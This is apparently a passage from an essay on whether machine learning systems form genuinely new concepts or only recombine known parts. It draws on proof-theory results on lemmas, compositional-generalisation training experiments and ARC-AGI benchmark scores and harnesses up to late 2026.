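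Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people chose helpers to suit the patterns still to come. Methods that only compress past solutions did not explain people's choices, and neither did the helpers created by the language model GPT-5.2. The researchers analysed the helpers created most often across all participants, so the result describes the group better than any one person. It also doesn't explain how people predict what they will need. But it suggests that forming a useful abstraction involves predicting future problems as well as compressing solutions to past ones, and DreamCoder's compression phase does only the second.

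### Definitions and lemmas

Logicians have spent much longer studying whether a new term adds anything, and they have exact standards for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional account sets two requirements for a definition. The first, eliminability, is that every sentence containing the new term must have an equivalent in the old language. The second, conservativeness, is that the definition must not make any sentence of the old language provable that was not provable before.

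Suppose we define a number as "middling" if it is greater than 3 and less than 10. We can replace any sentence about middling numbers with one about numbers between 3 and 10, and the word does not help us prove anything new about 3 or 10. The entry adds that a definition can still supply "a new conceptual resource", because the old language may have had no single predicate for these numbers. Whether a term can be replaced, and whether it lets us prove anything new, both depend on the old language, so a term that is dispensable in one language may be indispensable in another.

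A proof can also do without its lemmas, which are intermediate results proved once and reused as needed. Logicians call the use of a lemma a "cut", and in the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen gave a procedure for removing all cuts from a proof in standard logic. The LessWrong forum post *how to eliminate cut* explains that this amounts to eliminating lemmas automatically.

But the resulting proof may be far too long for anyone to write down. Suppose we know that 0 is reachable and that if a number is reachable, so is the next one. To prove without lemmas that 65,536 is reachable, we have to apply the second rule 65,536 times. With lemmas, we can first prove that we can go up by 2 from any reachable number, then use that result twice to prove that we can go up by 4, and so on. After 16 lemmas, we can go up by 65,536 in one step.

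More complicated lemmas shorten proofs much more. *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) uses such lemmas to improve an earlier result by Statman and Orevkov. Some theorems have short proofs with lemmas, but every proof without them has a length of at least 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on. The height of this stack of exponents is close to the number of layers of "if", "for all" and similar terms in the most complex lemma. A stack of five twos has almost 20,000 digits.

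Buss's theorems are artificial, and ordinary mathematics might not need such extreme shortcuts. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) therefore examined MathLib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. The version they used has about 460,000 entries, which build on one another in up to about 300 layers. A typical entry is 50 to 120 words and symbols long, however many layers lie beneath it. If every reference is replaced with what it stands for, the length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest entry expands to about 10<sup>104</sup> basic terms.

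That number is not a lower bound, since there may be a much shorter proof in basic terms that expanding the entry would not produce. Buss's result rules out such a proof only for theorems that logicians constructed for the purpose. Together, the two results make it very likely that mathematicians need their definitions and lemmas in practice, though not in principle.

Faster machines would make little difference. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even AI systems a billion times faster than people would need nested definitions. A billion is about 2<sup>30</sup>, so if each layer doubles the length, a billionfold speedup makes up for about 30 of the 300 layers.

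Aksenov and colleagues also proved that how much names can shorten strings of symbols depends on whether the order of the symbols matters. If it doesn't, as when adding ones to make a number, a few names such as "ten", "hundred" and "thousand" shorten long strings enormously. If the order matters and no two arrangements are equivalent, even a fairly large set of names cannot shorten every string by more than a fixed factor. Human mathematics behaves like the case where order doesn't matter, which fits Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis. But mathematicians may have stayed with the parts of mathematics that they could compress, in which case the rest could be very different.

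Lemmas can also come from compression. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that runs Gentzen's procedure backwards. It takes a proof without lemmas, finds a compressed description of the terms in it, and works out lemmas that achieve this compression. The new proof can be exponentially shorter. This is close to what DreamCoder does with programs, and it has the same limitation of needing the long version first. If the long proof would have 10<sup>104</sup> steps, nobody can write it down to compress it, so the learner has to build the lemmas up from easier theorems or guess them in advance.

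### Does it matter that a concept is eliminable in principle?

The distinction matters for what a system could ever express. A solver whose language can't express rotation will never rotate anything, however long it runs, and a universal language has no such gap. Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a truly new concept is about this kind of limit. But the distinction doesn't matter much for which problems a system will solve this year, because a concept that takes 10<sup>72</sup> years to find won't be found in time, even if some combination of the old ones would express it.

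The computation needed to reach a concept by recombination is a matter of degree, so there is no point at which recombination becomes concept formation. Researchers can still find out which concepts are within reach for a given set of components and a given computing budget. That boundary moves as computers get faster, but it is still meaningful if the budget is stated.

Carey could make the stronger objection that pupils who learn about density also give up their old concept of heaviness, whereas DreamCoder only extends its language and never has to give up a function because the idea behind it was confused. In principle, a learner that compresses could also replace a concept, since it should prefer two separate concepts to one with many exceptions if the two describe the world more briefly. But all its existing programs use the old concept, so it has to rewrite many of them before the change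 brings any benefit. This may be why conceptual change is so slow in people, but DreamCoder's results don't show that compression can achieve it.

### Four tests for a new abstraction

If the difference is one of cost, researchers can test for new abstractions without first settling what a concept is. A system has formed a new abstraction to the extent that

- it could not have built the abstraction from its old components within a stated budget
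- having the abstraction makes other problems cheaper to solve
- the saving extends to kinds of problem that played no part in forming it
- it keeps the abstraction for later use.

Under the first test, whether something counts as new depends on how many candidates the solver can try. *Find-objects* is new for the solver with 64 components if it can try a billion candidates, but not if it can try a hundred billion. "Paint the largest object the colour of the smallest" is not new for a solver that can express it in one of 36 programs, even if nobody has ever written that rule down.

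This test is harder to apply to language models, because nobody can list their components. Researchers could give an earlier version of a model a very large number of tries at a problem and see whether it ever succeeds. If it never does and a later version does, the later version has gained something. They would also have to check that the later version's training data did not contain the solution, since a concept supplied by someone else would be new to the model but not invented by it.

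The second test excludes memorised answers. Ellis and colleagues found that versions of DreamCoder that stored whole solutions, instead of looking for common pieces, solved fewer new problems than the full system. The third test is stricter. DreamCoder's general inverse square law would pass it if the system had formed the law from gravity alone and then used it for electric force. o3's idea of a missing colour would probably fail, because few other puzzles depend on it.

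The last test is more about learning than about concepts. Someone who works out an idea and forgets it by the next day still had the idea. But a system that forgets an idea has to work it out from scratch each time, so it cannot build harder ideas on it. A model that invents its own notation during a game has formed a lasting abstraction only if it can still use that notation in the next game.

Carey's account of counting does well on all four tests. Children take a long time to learn what "seven" means, and the knowledge then helps with many other problems, applies to any kind of object and lasts for life. But the computer model that learned to count by combining 15 components also produced a procedure that would pass the second and third tests. The tests can therefore show that a learner has gained something important without showing that it went beyond recombination. Someone who thinks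 the difference lies in the resources that learning takes would have nothing further to find out.

### What each view predicts

The four views are easier to compare by their predictions. Useful evidence comes from experiments that test a model for a skill kept out of its training, puzzles unfamiliar to the solver, and discoveries made by machines. The predictions in the table are for current kinds of machines, and some overlap.

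| View | Training with a skill held out | Unfamiliar puzzles | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination is enough | A model that has learned the parts can learn to combine them, but fails if a part is missing | Better search raises scores even if the stock of components stays the same | Machines make major discoveries by combining known methods |
| New concepts are necessary | More training does not help once a task needs a concept that the old parts cannot express | Machines match people until a puzzle requires a new concept | Machines answer questions posed in existing terms but do not produce new theories |
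| Machines mostly retrieve | Success falls as close matches disappear from the training data, even if every part is still there | Scores drop when a familiar rule appears in an unfamiliar form | The decisive step turns out to be in earlier work |
| The difference is one of cost | Success falls gradually with distance from known skills, and easier tasks in between help | Storing useful pieces from earlier puzzles makes later ones cheaper | Machines introduce new concepts where these shorten much later work, and get further if they can keep them |

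## Training experiments that hold skills out

Researchers can test whether a model built a solution or remembered one by inventing a task, teaching the model its parts, and keeping some combinations of those parts out of the training data. A model that solves the missing combinations must have put the parts together itself. Researchers can also leave out a part to see how the model does when recombining the parts it knows isn't enough.

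Most of these experiments train a model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Researchers then measure accuracy on combinations from the training data, new combinations of the same parts, longer combinations, and sometimes problems that need a part the model never practised. Lake and Baroni's SCAN used much the same tests, with "jump twice" among the combinations left out of training.

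### Skill-Mix and OMEGA

An older approach relies on counting. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, picked a few skills at random from a long list and asked chatbots for a text that used all of them. They drew on work by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, and their argument was that there are too many sets of skills for a model to have seen them all. With 1,000 skills taken five at a time, the number of sets is

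```
(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1)  ≈  8 × 10^12
```

The argument is weaker than it seems from the eight trillion possible sets, because one page can cover many sets. A page that uses 20 skills covers 15,504 sets of five, so about 530 million such pages could in principle cover them all. Real pages would repeat the common sets and miss most of the rare ones, so a random set is still likely to be new. But the skills in a new set may not be hard to combine, since a paragraph can have a metaphor in one sentence and an unrelated syllogism in the next.

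In mathematics the parts have to interact. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote generators for 40 types of problem and paired training problems with test problems in three ways, which they named after Boden's three kinds of creativity:

| Split | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
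| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words one can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts | Count the *n*-letter words one can make from three letters, with *n* − 1 copies of each |

One can solve the last training problem by going through the cases with three Cs, two Cs and one C. The test problem is easier to solve by counting too many words and subtracting the impossible ones. With unlimited copies of each letter there would be 3<sup>*n*</sup> words, and only the three that repeat a single letter *n* times are impossible, so the answer is 3<sup>*n*</sup> − 3.

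The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 1,000 problems for each kind of split. On harder versions of familiar problems, accuracy rose by 53 percentage points for logic puzzles but only 8 for geometry. Models that had mastered both skills in a pair almost always failed to combine them. On transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

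3<sup>*n*</sup> − 3 requires only counting and subtraction, which the model surely knew, so the transformative failures are weak evidence that machines cannot form new concepts. Training had rewarded a different method on problems that looked the same, and the model kept using it. When the task was finding the rank of a matrix, the model did worse on the transformative problems after training than before.

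### Composing string functions

The compositional failures have a simpler possible explanation, which is that nothing in the training rewarded combining skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that change strings of characters. The functions had meaningless names, so the model couldn't guess what they did. Two of them were:

```
func_15:  put « and » around every character
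func_16:  delete any character that repeats the one before it
```

The order of the functions matters. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b», because after the brackets are added no two neighbouring characters are the same.

The model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, first learned each function by imitating correct solutions. After that, the prompts identified the functions only by name. Yuan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model on compositions of two functions from one group and tested it on functions from another. Its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on compositions of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on compositions of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero on both, as did fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems.

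At 90% accuracy per function, the model would solve 73% of three-function problems if compounding errors were the only difficulty. It solved less than half that share, perhaps partly because intermediate strings can be longer and harder to process. After training, 55% of its failures were mistakes about a single function. Earlier, it had often ignored the composition or got the relationship between the functions wrong.

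Some of what the model learned also applied outside string functions. In the game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic skills for Countdown but had practised composition only on strings reached 35% on three-step Countdown problems.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning doesn't increase language models' reasoning capacity. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, giving each model up to hundreds of tries per problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given enough tries. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters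 solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. A model that solves a problem once in every 50 tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128, so training that raises its success rate from 2% to 90% helps a lot when it gets one try but little when it gets 128. The researchers also read the original models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found that most of the correct answers were not lucky guesses. Models trained to imitate a stronger model did gain new solutions.

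They acknowledge that with an astronomical number of tries, even random symbols would eventually spell out a correct solution. Whether an ability was "already there" therefore depends on how much search is allowed, just as it does for a new abstraction.

Critics replied with problems that the original model almost never solves. Reinforcement learning struggles with such problems because when every attempt fails, it has no success to reinforce. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), several of the OMEGA researchers addressed this by giving partial credit. They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots, and invented a programming language for the solutions. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 tries per puzzle, and training that rewarded only complete solutions didn't help. The researchers then rewarded programs for the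 share of tests they passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose sharply until the model solved the whole family.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what it could find by repeated guessing, although people had to supply the intermediate goals. Sun and colleagues also trained models on another task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. These models still did worst when a problem called for a different approach.

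Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. It learned rules that replace a string with a letter, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". It then had to reduce a long string to one letter within a length limit. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed the limit, so the network needed shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a".

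Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries each. Afterwards, it could solve problems this hard within 16 tries. It first got better at the single steps, and valid shortcuts overtook single steps after about 12,500 rounds of training. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were already familiar from earlier in training. They work similarly to DreamCoder's library, but are stored in the network's weights.

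The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time, using a valid shortcut each time. In seven of nine cases it also correctly simplified "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X, which its training had never required. The second part can never be true, so this simplification resembles the shortcuts the model had practised. The extension is small, but it is evidence that the model had learned an operation and not just memorised strings.

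### Learning the parts first

A model's earlier training may determine which side of this dispute looks right. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, invented thousands of biographies and divided the facts into two groups. The model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, memorised one group in training and received the other only in the text of a question. For example, one question could be about the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The model might have to read in the question who the editor is, then recall who the partner is and what the partner does.

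The questions followed paths of two to five relations, such as "editor, business partner, occupation". Some test questions used familiar paths with different people, and others used new paths made of familiar relations. The hardest included a relation that never appeared in the training questions. The model may still have learned what a word like "advisor" means from general text, so the relation was not necessarily a new concept.

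| Supervised fine-tuning on | Familiar paths | New paths | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and reading, separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Questions that combine them | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model that imitated solutions to combined questions did far better than the one that learned the two skills separately, except on questions with a new relation. Both models then went through reinforcement learning. The model that had learned the skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy on all three kinds of question after practising on 12,800 combined questions, while the other gained very little. That disadvantage remained when Cheng and colleagues gave both models the same number of examples to imitate, with the same numbers of steps.

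Models that had learned only recall, or only reading, didn't generalise well after the same reinforcement learning, so both skills were necessary. The recombination view predicts this, since a model can't combine a skill it hasn't learned.

Cheng and colleagues also repeated Yue and colleagues' comparison. For the model that started with combined questions, the version without reinforcement learning caught up after about 32 tries, so reinforcement learning seemed only to make existing solutions more likely. For the model that started with separate skills, the version with reinforcement learning was still well ahead at 512 tries. Before reinforcement learning, this model typically went wrong less than a fifth of the way along the path, usually when reading a fact from the question. Afterwards, its first mistake came on average 72% of the way along, and 70% of its mistakes were failures to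 recall a fact. It had apparently learned to connect the two sources and was now limited by its memory.

### Skills and routing

Some problems don't simply feed the result of one step into the next, and solving them takes more than knowing each step. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills from routing, which determines where each step gets its input. They reused 24 of the string functions from the earlier study and added ten routing patterns. In one pattern, the third step receives only the first step's result, and in another it receives the first two results joined together.

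After learning to imitate three-step solutions, a model solved 4.8% of new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single steps raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-step problems raised it to 42.6%. Training on three-step problems also made the model much better at single functions, although it had never practised them alone.

Kong and colleagues explain this with the idea that worked examples leave skills and routing entangled. If every example shows one standard solution, a learner can imitate it without working out which part does what. In reinforcement learning the model tries variations, and the rewards reveal which choices matter. Suppose a model makes some choice in a share *p* of its attempts, and its success rate is higher by Δ when it does. The force with which training favours that choice is then proportional to

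```
p × (1 − p) × Δ
```

If the model makes the choice in half its attempts, *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25. If it makes the choice once in 1,000 attempts, the value is about 0.001, and training favours the choice 250 times more weakly. If it never makes the choice, the value is zero. This would explain why the Manufactoria model made little progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. It also limits the method, because reinforcement learning can't directly strengthen a step that the model never takes.

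The researchers removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning stage, along with every problem that used them, and accuracy on problems with those functions fell. Adding the functions back as single steps helped little with longer problems, but adding them back in short compositions recovered much of the lost accuracy. The same happened when they removed a routing pattern. In these tests, supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model what the missing functions did, so it lacked only practice with them.

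A separate experiment left four functions out of supervised fine-tuning but included them in reinforcement learning. The resulting model's accuracy on new three-step problems was 36%, compared with 55% for a model that had seen every function from the start. The two models did almost equally well on problems they had trained on, so a test without new combinations would not have shown the difference.

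### Longer chains and unpractised operations

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same advantage for combined practice in tasks that use standard ways of organising data in a computer. One is the binary search tree, which keeps numbers in order by placing smaller ones to the left and larger ones to the right. A single operation might insert or delete a number, while a combined task might mix many insertions and deletions, each applied to the result of the one before.

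In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained by reinforcement learning on either single operations or combined tasks, with problems of length 5 to 10, and tested on lengths up to 30. Training on single operations did little for combined tasks, especially those that mixed insertions with deletions, while training on combined tasks helped with both kinds of task. The gap was widest on a task that required solving several branches separately and then merging them. The model could do the individual operations almost perfectly after either kind of training. But as the problems grew, its accuracy on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero after single-operation training, and dropped sharply even after combined training. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B showed the same pattern on mixed insertions and deletions.

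Dziri and colleagues had blamed compounding errors for failures on long multiplications. He and colleagues show that compounding is only part of the problem. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

```
chance of failing the whole task  ≤  C × error rate on single operations
```

where *C* depends on how well the single-operation practice covers the situations that arise in the whole task. In an invented example, a task has nine ordinary steps and one deletion that comes straight after an insertion. If practice contains the same nine-to-one mixture, *C* is 10, and a model with an error rate of 0.1% fails at most 1% of tasks. If only one practice example in 1,000 resembles the deletion, *C* is 1,000, and the model could fail every time. It could have the same 0.1% error rate by getting everything right except that one kind of step.

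Transfer from single operations is even harder when a task involves merging branches. Some decisions in such a task never come up in single-operation practice, so perfect accuracy in practice doesn't guarantee success on the whole task. Transfer from whole tasks to single operations is easier, because a model can't complete whole tasks reliably without getting the first step right.

He and colleagues then tried tasks that needed operations the model had not been trained on. One was to build a k-d tree, which resembles a binary search tree but stores points, comparing them by one coordinate at the first level, the next at the second level, and so on. Another described an ordinary situation, such as scheduling medical appointments, and the model had to work out which data structure applied. Combined training improved performance only modestly on these tasks.

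That result fits the prediction that a model struggles when a part is missing. It is also consistent with the view that machines need new concepts, but it is weak evidence for it. A solver that can compare numbers and keep track of levels can already express the rule for a k-d tree, and Qwen3-4B's training data probably included k-d trees before the experiment began. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to hold out a concept that the model could not express with its remaining parts, and none of these studies did.

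### Where the results conflict

The studies agree that learning individual skills doesn't automatically teach a model to combine them, but they differ on what a model should learn first. Cheng and colleagues got better results when the model learned its skills separately before reinforcement learning, while Kong and colleagues got better results from starting with combined examples. This may be because reinforcement learning, as Kong and colleagues also found, helped most when its combinations were different from those in supervised fine-tuning, and least when the model had already seen them all. In Cheng's experiment, the model that started with combined questions then practised more questions of the same kind, so it may have had little left to learn.

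Studies disagree more sharply about whether reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills at all. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) used 119 operations on coloured grids like those in ARC-AGI. The model saw examples of a transformation and had to write the program that produced it. When the model had learned only one-step programs, reinforcement learning did not enable it to write two-step ones. After imitating 250 well-chosen two-step programs, it could solve about a third of new two-step problems within 64 tries. Reinforcement learning then raised that share by 2 percentage points, but gave no improvement when the model was allowed 256 or more tries. It never produced a useful gain on three-step problems.

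The examples had to be well chosen because many two-step programs have a one-step equivalent. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it 180 degrees. Ma and Anand found that a model trained on such programs learned almost nothing about composition, even with ten times as many examples.

The results probably conflict because the tasks differ. In the string experiments, the problem states which functions to apply and in what order, so the model only has to carry out the program. Ma and Anand's model has to find the program, and 119 operations give over 14,000 ordered pairs. Chollet's claim about fluid intelligence concerns finding programs, so the grid experiment is more relevant to it than the success with strings. However, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning on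 Countdown, where the model also has to find the expression, carried over to problems with more numbers and to new arrangements of the operations. Countdown uses only the familiar operations of arithmetic, though, and the models remained weak on some arrangements in which most of the computation is in the right-hand part of the expression.

The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed also seem to conflict with *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), which reports that reinforcement learning produced no new strategies. The models did arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. In some problems they had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others they were given the result and had to find the starting number. A model that had already learned to work both forwards and backwards worked out which method suited each problem, and its accuracy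 rose to at least 95%. A model that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60% and never began to work backwards, although this only requires applying the opposite operations in reverse order.

The shortcut from "bae" to "a" only requires leaving out an intermediate line, which the network might do by accident. Working backwards takes a series of unfamiliar choices. By Kong's formula, training can't favour a choice that the model never makes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also stopped after at most 1,000 training steps. That may have been too early, but nobody knows how long the model would have needed.

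### From small models to frontier systems

None of these experiments trained a frontier model. The largest models had about 30 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Some results held across the sizes tested. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters as in those with 1.5 billion. Ma and Anand's models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters, all needed well-chosen two-step examples, although the larger ones learned more from them.

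*Composition-RL* (2026) used ordinary problems instead of invented symbols, and joined them so that the answer to one was needed for the next. It compared reinforcement learning on pairs of problems with reinforcement learning on single ones, and tested the models on chains of three:

| Parameters | Single problems | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
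| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The two larger models started higher and gained less, but even the largest gained 20 points. Practice on single problems had therefore not taught it everything about linking them. He and colleagues saw something similar in a small trial where Qwen3-4B had to call software tools. Practice with requests that needed one call didn't prepare it well for requests that needed several.

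The successes probably carry over to frontier systems better than the failures. If a model with 4 billion parameters can turn single steps into reusable shortcuts, there is no obvious reason a much larger one couldn't. A small model's failure is less informative, because a frontier model has learned more components and been trained on far more combinations of them. For example, the failures on transformative problems in OMEGA came from a 7-billion-parameter model after 1,000 training problems, so they are poor evidence about systems that now prove major theorems.

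The central comparison is also harder to run on large models, because a frontier model's training data covers most operations that a researcher could think of leaving out. Researchers can invent new symbols or a new programming language, as they did with Manufactoria, but these may still express operations the model has already learned.

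## What the ARC-AGI results show

Researchers can't easily keep a skill out of a frontier model's training, so the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI are the closest substitute for testing a model on a skill it hasn't learned. In early 2024, language models could solve hardly any of these puzzles. By the end of 2026, the best models solved nearly all of them in all three versions of the test. We can't tell from the scores alone how the models solve the puzzles, or how much in the puzzles was new to them.

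### From 5% to 95% on the grids

On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's preview of o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per task, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. With 1,024 attempts per task instead of six, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

With 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 12 percentage points higher. That gain is small for that much extra computing, and it is weak evidence for the recombination view, since any solver that sometimes gets a task right will score higher with extra tries.

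The second version requires longer chains of steps, and Case and Danger note that its designers also removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve. People take about 300 seconds on each task, compared with 30 in the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical paper that introduced the third version.

ARC Prize runs a yearly competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the 2025 winners, a team called NVARC, solved 24% of the private tasks at 20 cents each. They trained their four-billion-parameter model on artificial puzzles before the test and on the examples in the test puzzles during it. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that three other teams passed the 85% target set in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

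Commercial models, which face no such limits on hardware, had passed 85% by the summer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. On the first version of ARC-AGI, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5%, so the tasks they still miss may be ambiguous rather than hard.

In late 2025, the company Poetiq put Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a refinement loop, a program that has the model propose a solution, check it and revise it. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task rose from 81 cents to about $31. The loop doesn't change the model's weights, so Gemini must have made better use of what it had already learned. Poetiq's programmers may also have contributed to the gain, because ARC Prize notes that such loops were still specific to one kind of task.

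### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy and lets the player discover the basics, while later levels require combining what the player learned in earlier ones. In a made-up example, the player might find in level one that a key slides a block until it hits a wall, and in level two that clicking on a red cell turns a wall sideways. Level four might require turning three walls in the right order so that the block stops on a marked cell.

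The score for a level compares the number of actions with a human baseline:

```
level score = ( human actions / machine actions )²
```

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets nothing, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the last makes up a third of the score. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit on a level, but the total can't exceed 100%.

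A typical person would score below 100%. When ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, it means that for each game, at least two of about ten testers finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

The formula counts only actions in the game, so a solver that imagines a thousand moves before making one is counted as taking one action. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence has the same feature. The score therefore penalises brute force in the game but not in the solver's own reasoning.

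When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two slightly newer models. A little over five months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. In one set of runs, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, but it found that once a frontier model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

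The comparison somewhat favors Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers for their time, with a $5 bonus for each game they completed, so they had little reason to save moves by thinking longer. Astra's run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted. But the result rules out the explanation that Astra succeeded by trying everything.

### What the harness changes

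A harness is the software around a model that passes it each new grid, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models, while the "Provider Adapter" lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With its own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
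| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize lists the higher score for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness.)

The standard harness carries the model's visible replies, which it can use for notes, over to the next turn, but discards the private reasoning behind each move. It also drops the oldest part of the game record when the record exceeds 175,000 characters. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move. When its researchers kept the private reasoning and had the model summarise a long history instead of losing the start of it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much.

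GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at "low" and 35.2% at "none". Oddly, it did worse with a little reasoning than with none, perhaps because a model that doesn't reason privately does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

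This matters for the dispute about recombination because some of the components a player needs come from the game itself. Someone who learns in level two that red cells turn walls can use that in level four if they remember it. Astra had the same weights in both conditions, so its 37 missing points with the standard harness must be due to losing what it had worked out, rather than to lacking concepts or being unable to form them.

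ARC Prize still reports the standard score and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. This position has some merit, because a model that must write its own notes has to select the discoveries it will need later. Earlier experiments with people who saved "helpers" for future patterns suggest that such foresight is part of forming a useful abstraction. Fable 5.2 seems better at this than GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra is slightly ahead when both can keep their reasoning. The score with memory is the better guide to the narrower question of whether a model can build a solution from parts it has understood, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

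Other harnesses give a model much more than memory. ARC Prize hired researchers to write harnesses for three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness developed at Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness's developers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited the first game, so the improvement is better evidence of their intelligence than of the model's. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about games, but it makes different companies' models harder to compare, which Chollet called "a potential parity issue" in remarks to The Decoder, a news site. He considered that acceptable as long as ARC Prize and others report the settings and the cost.

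### Astra's notes and tools

The notes that Astra chose to carry forward give some idea of how it plays. It kept track of objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand that it made up for each game. Two examples come from a game in which coloured mechanisms grow, shrink and rotate:

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)
```

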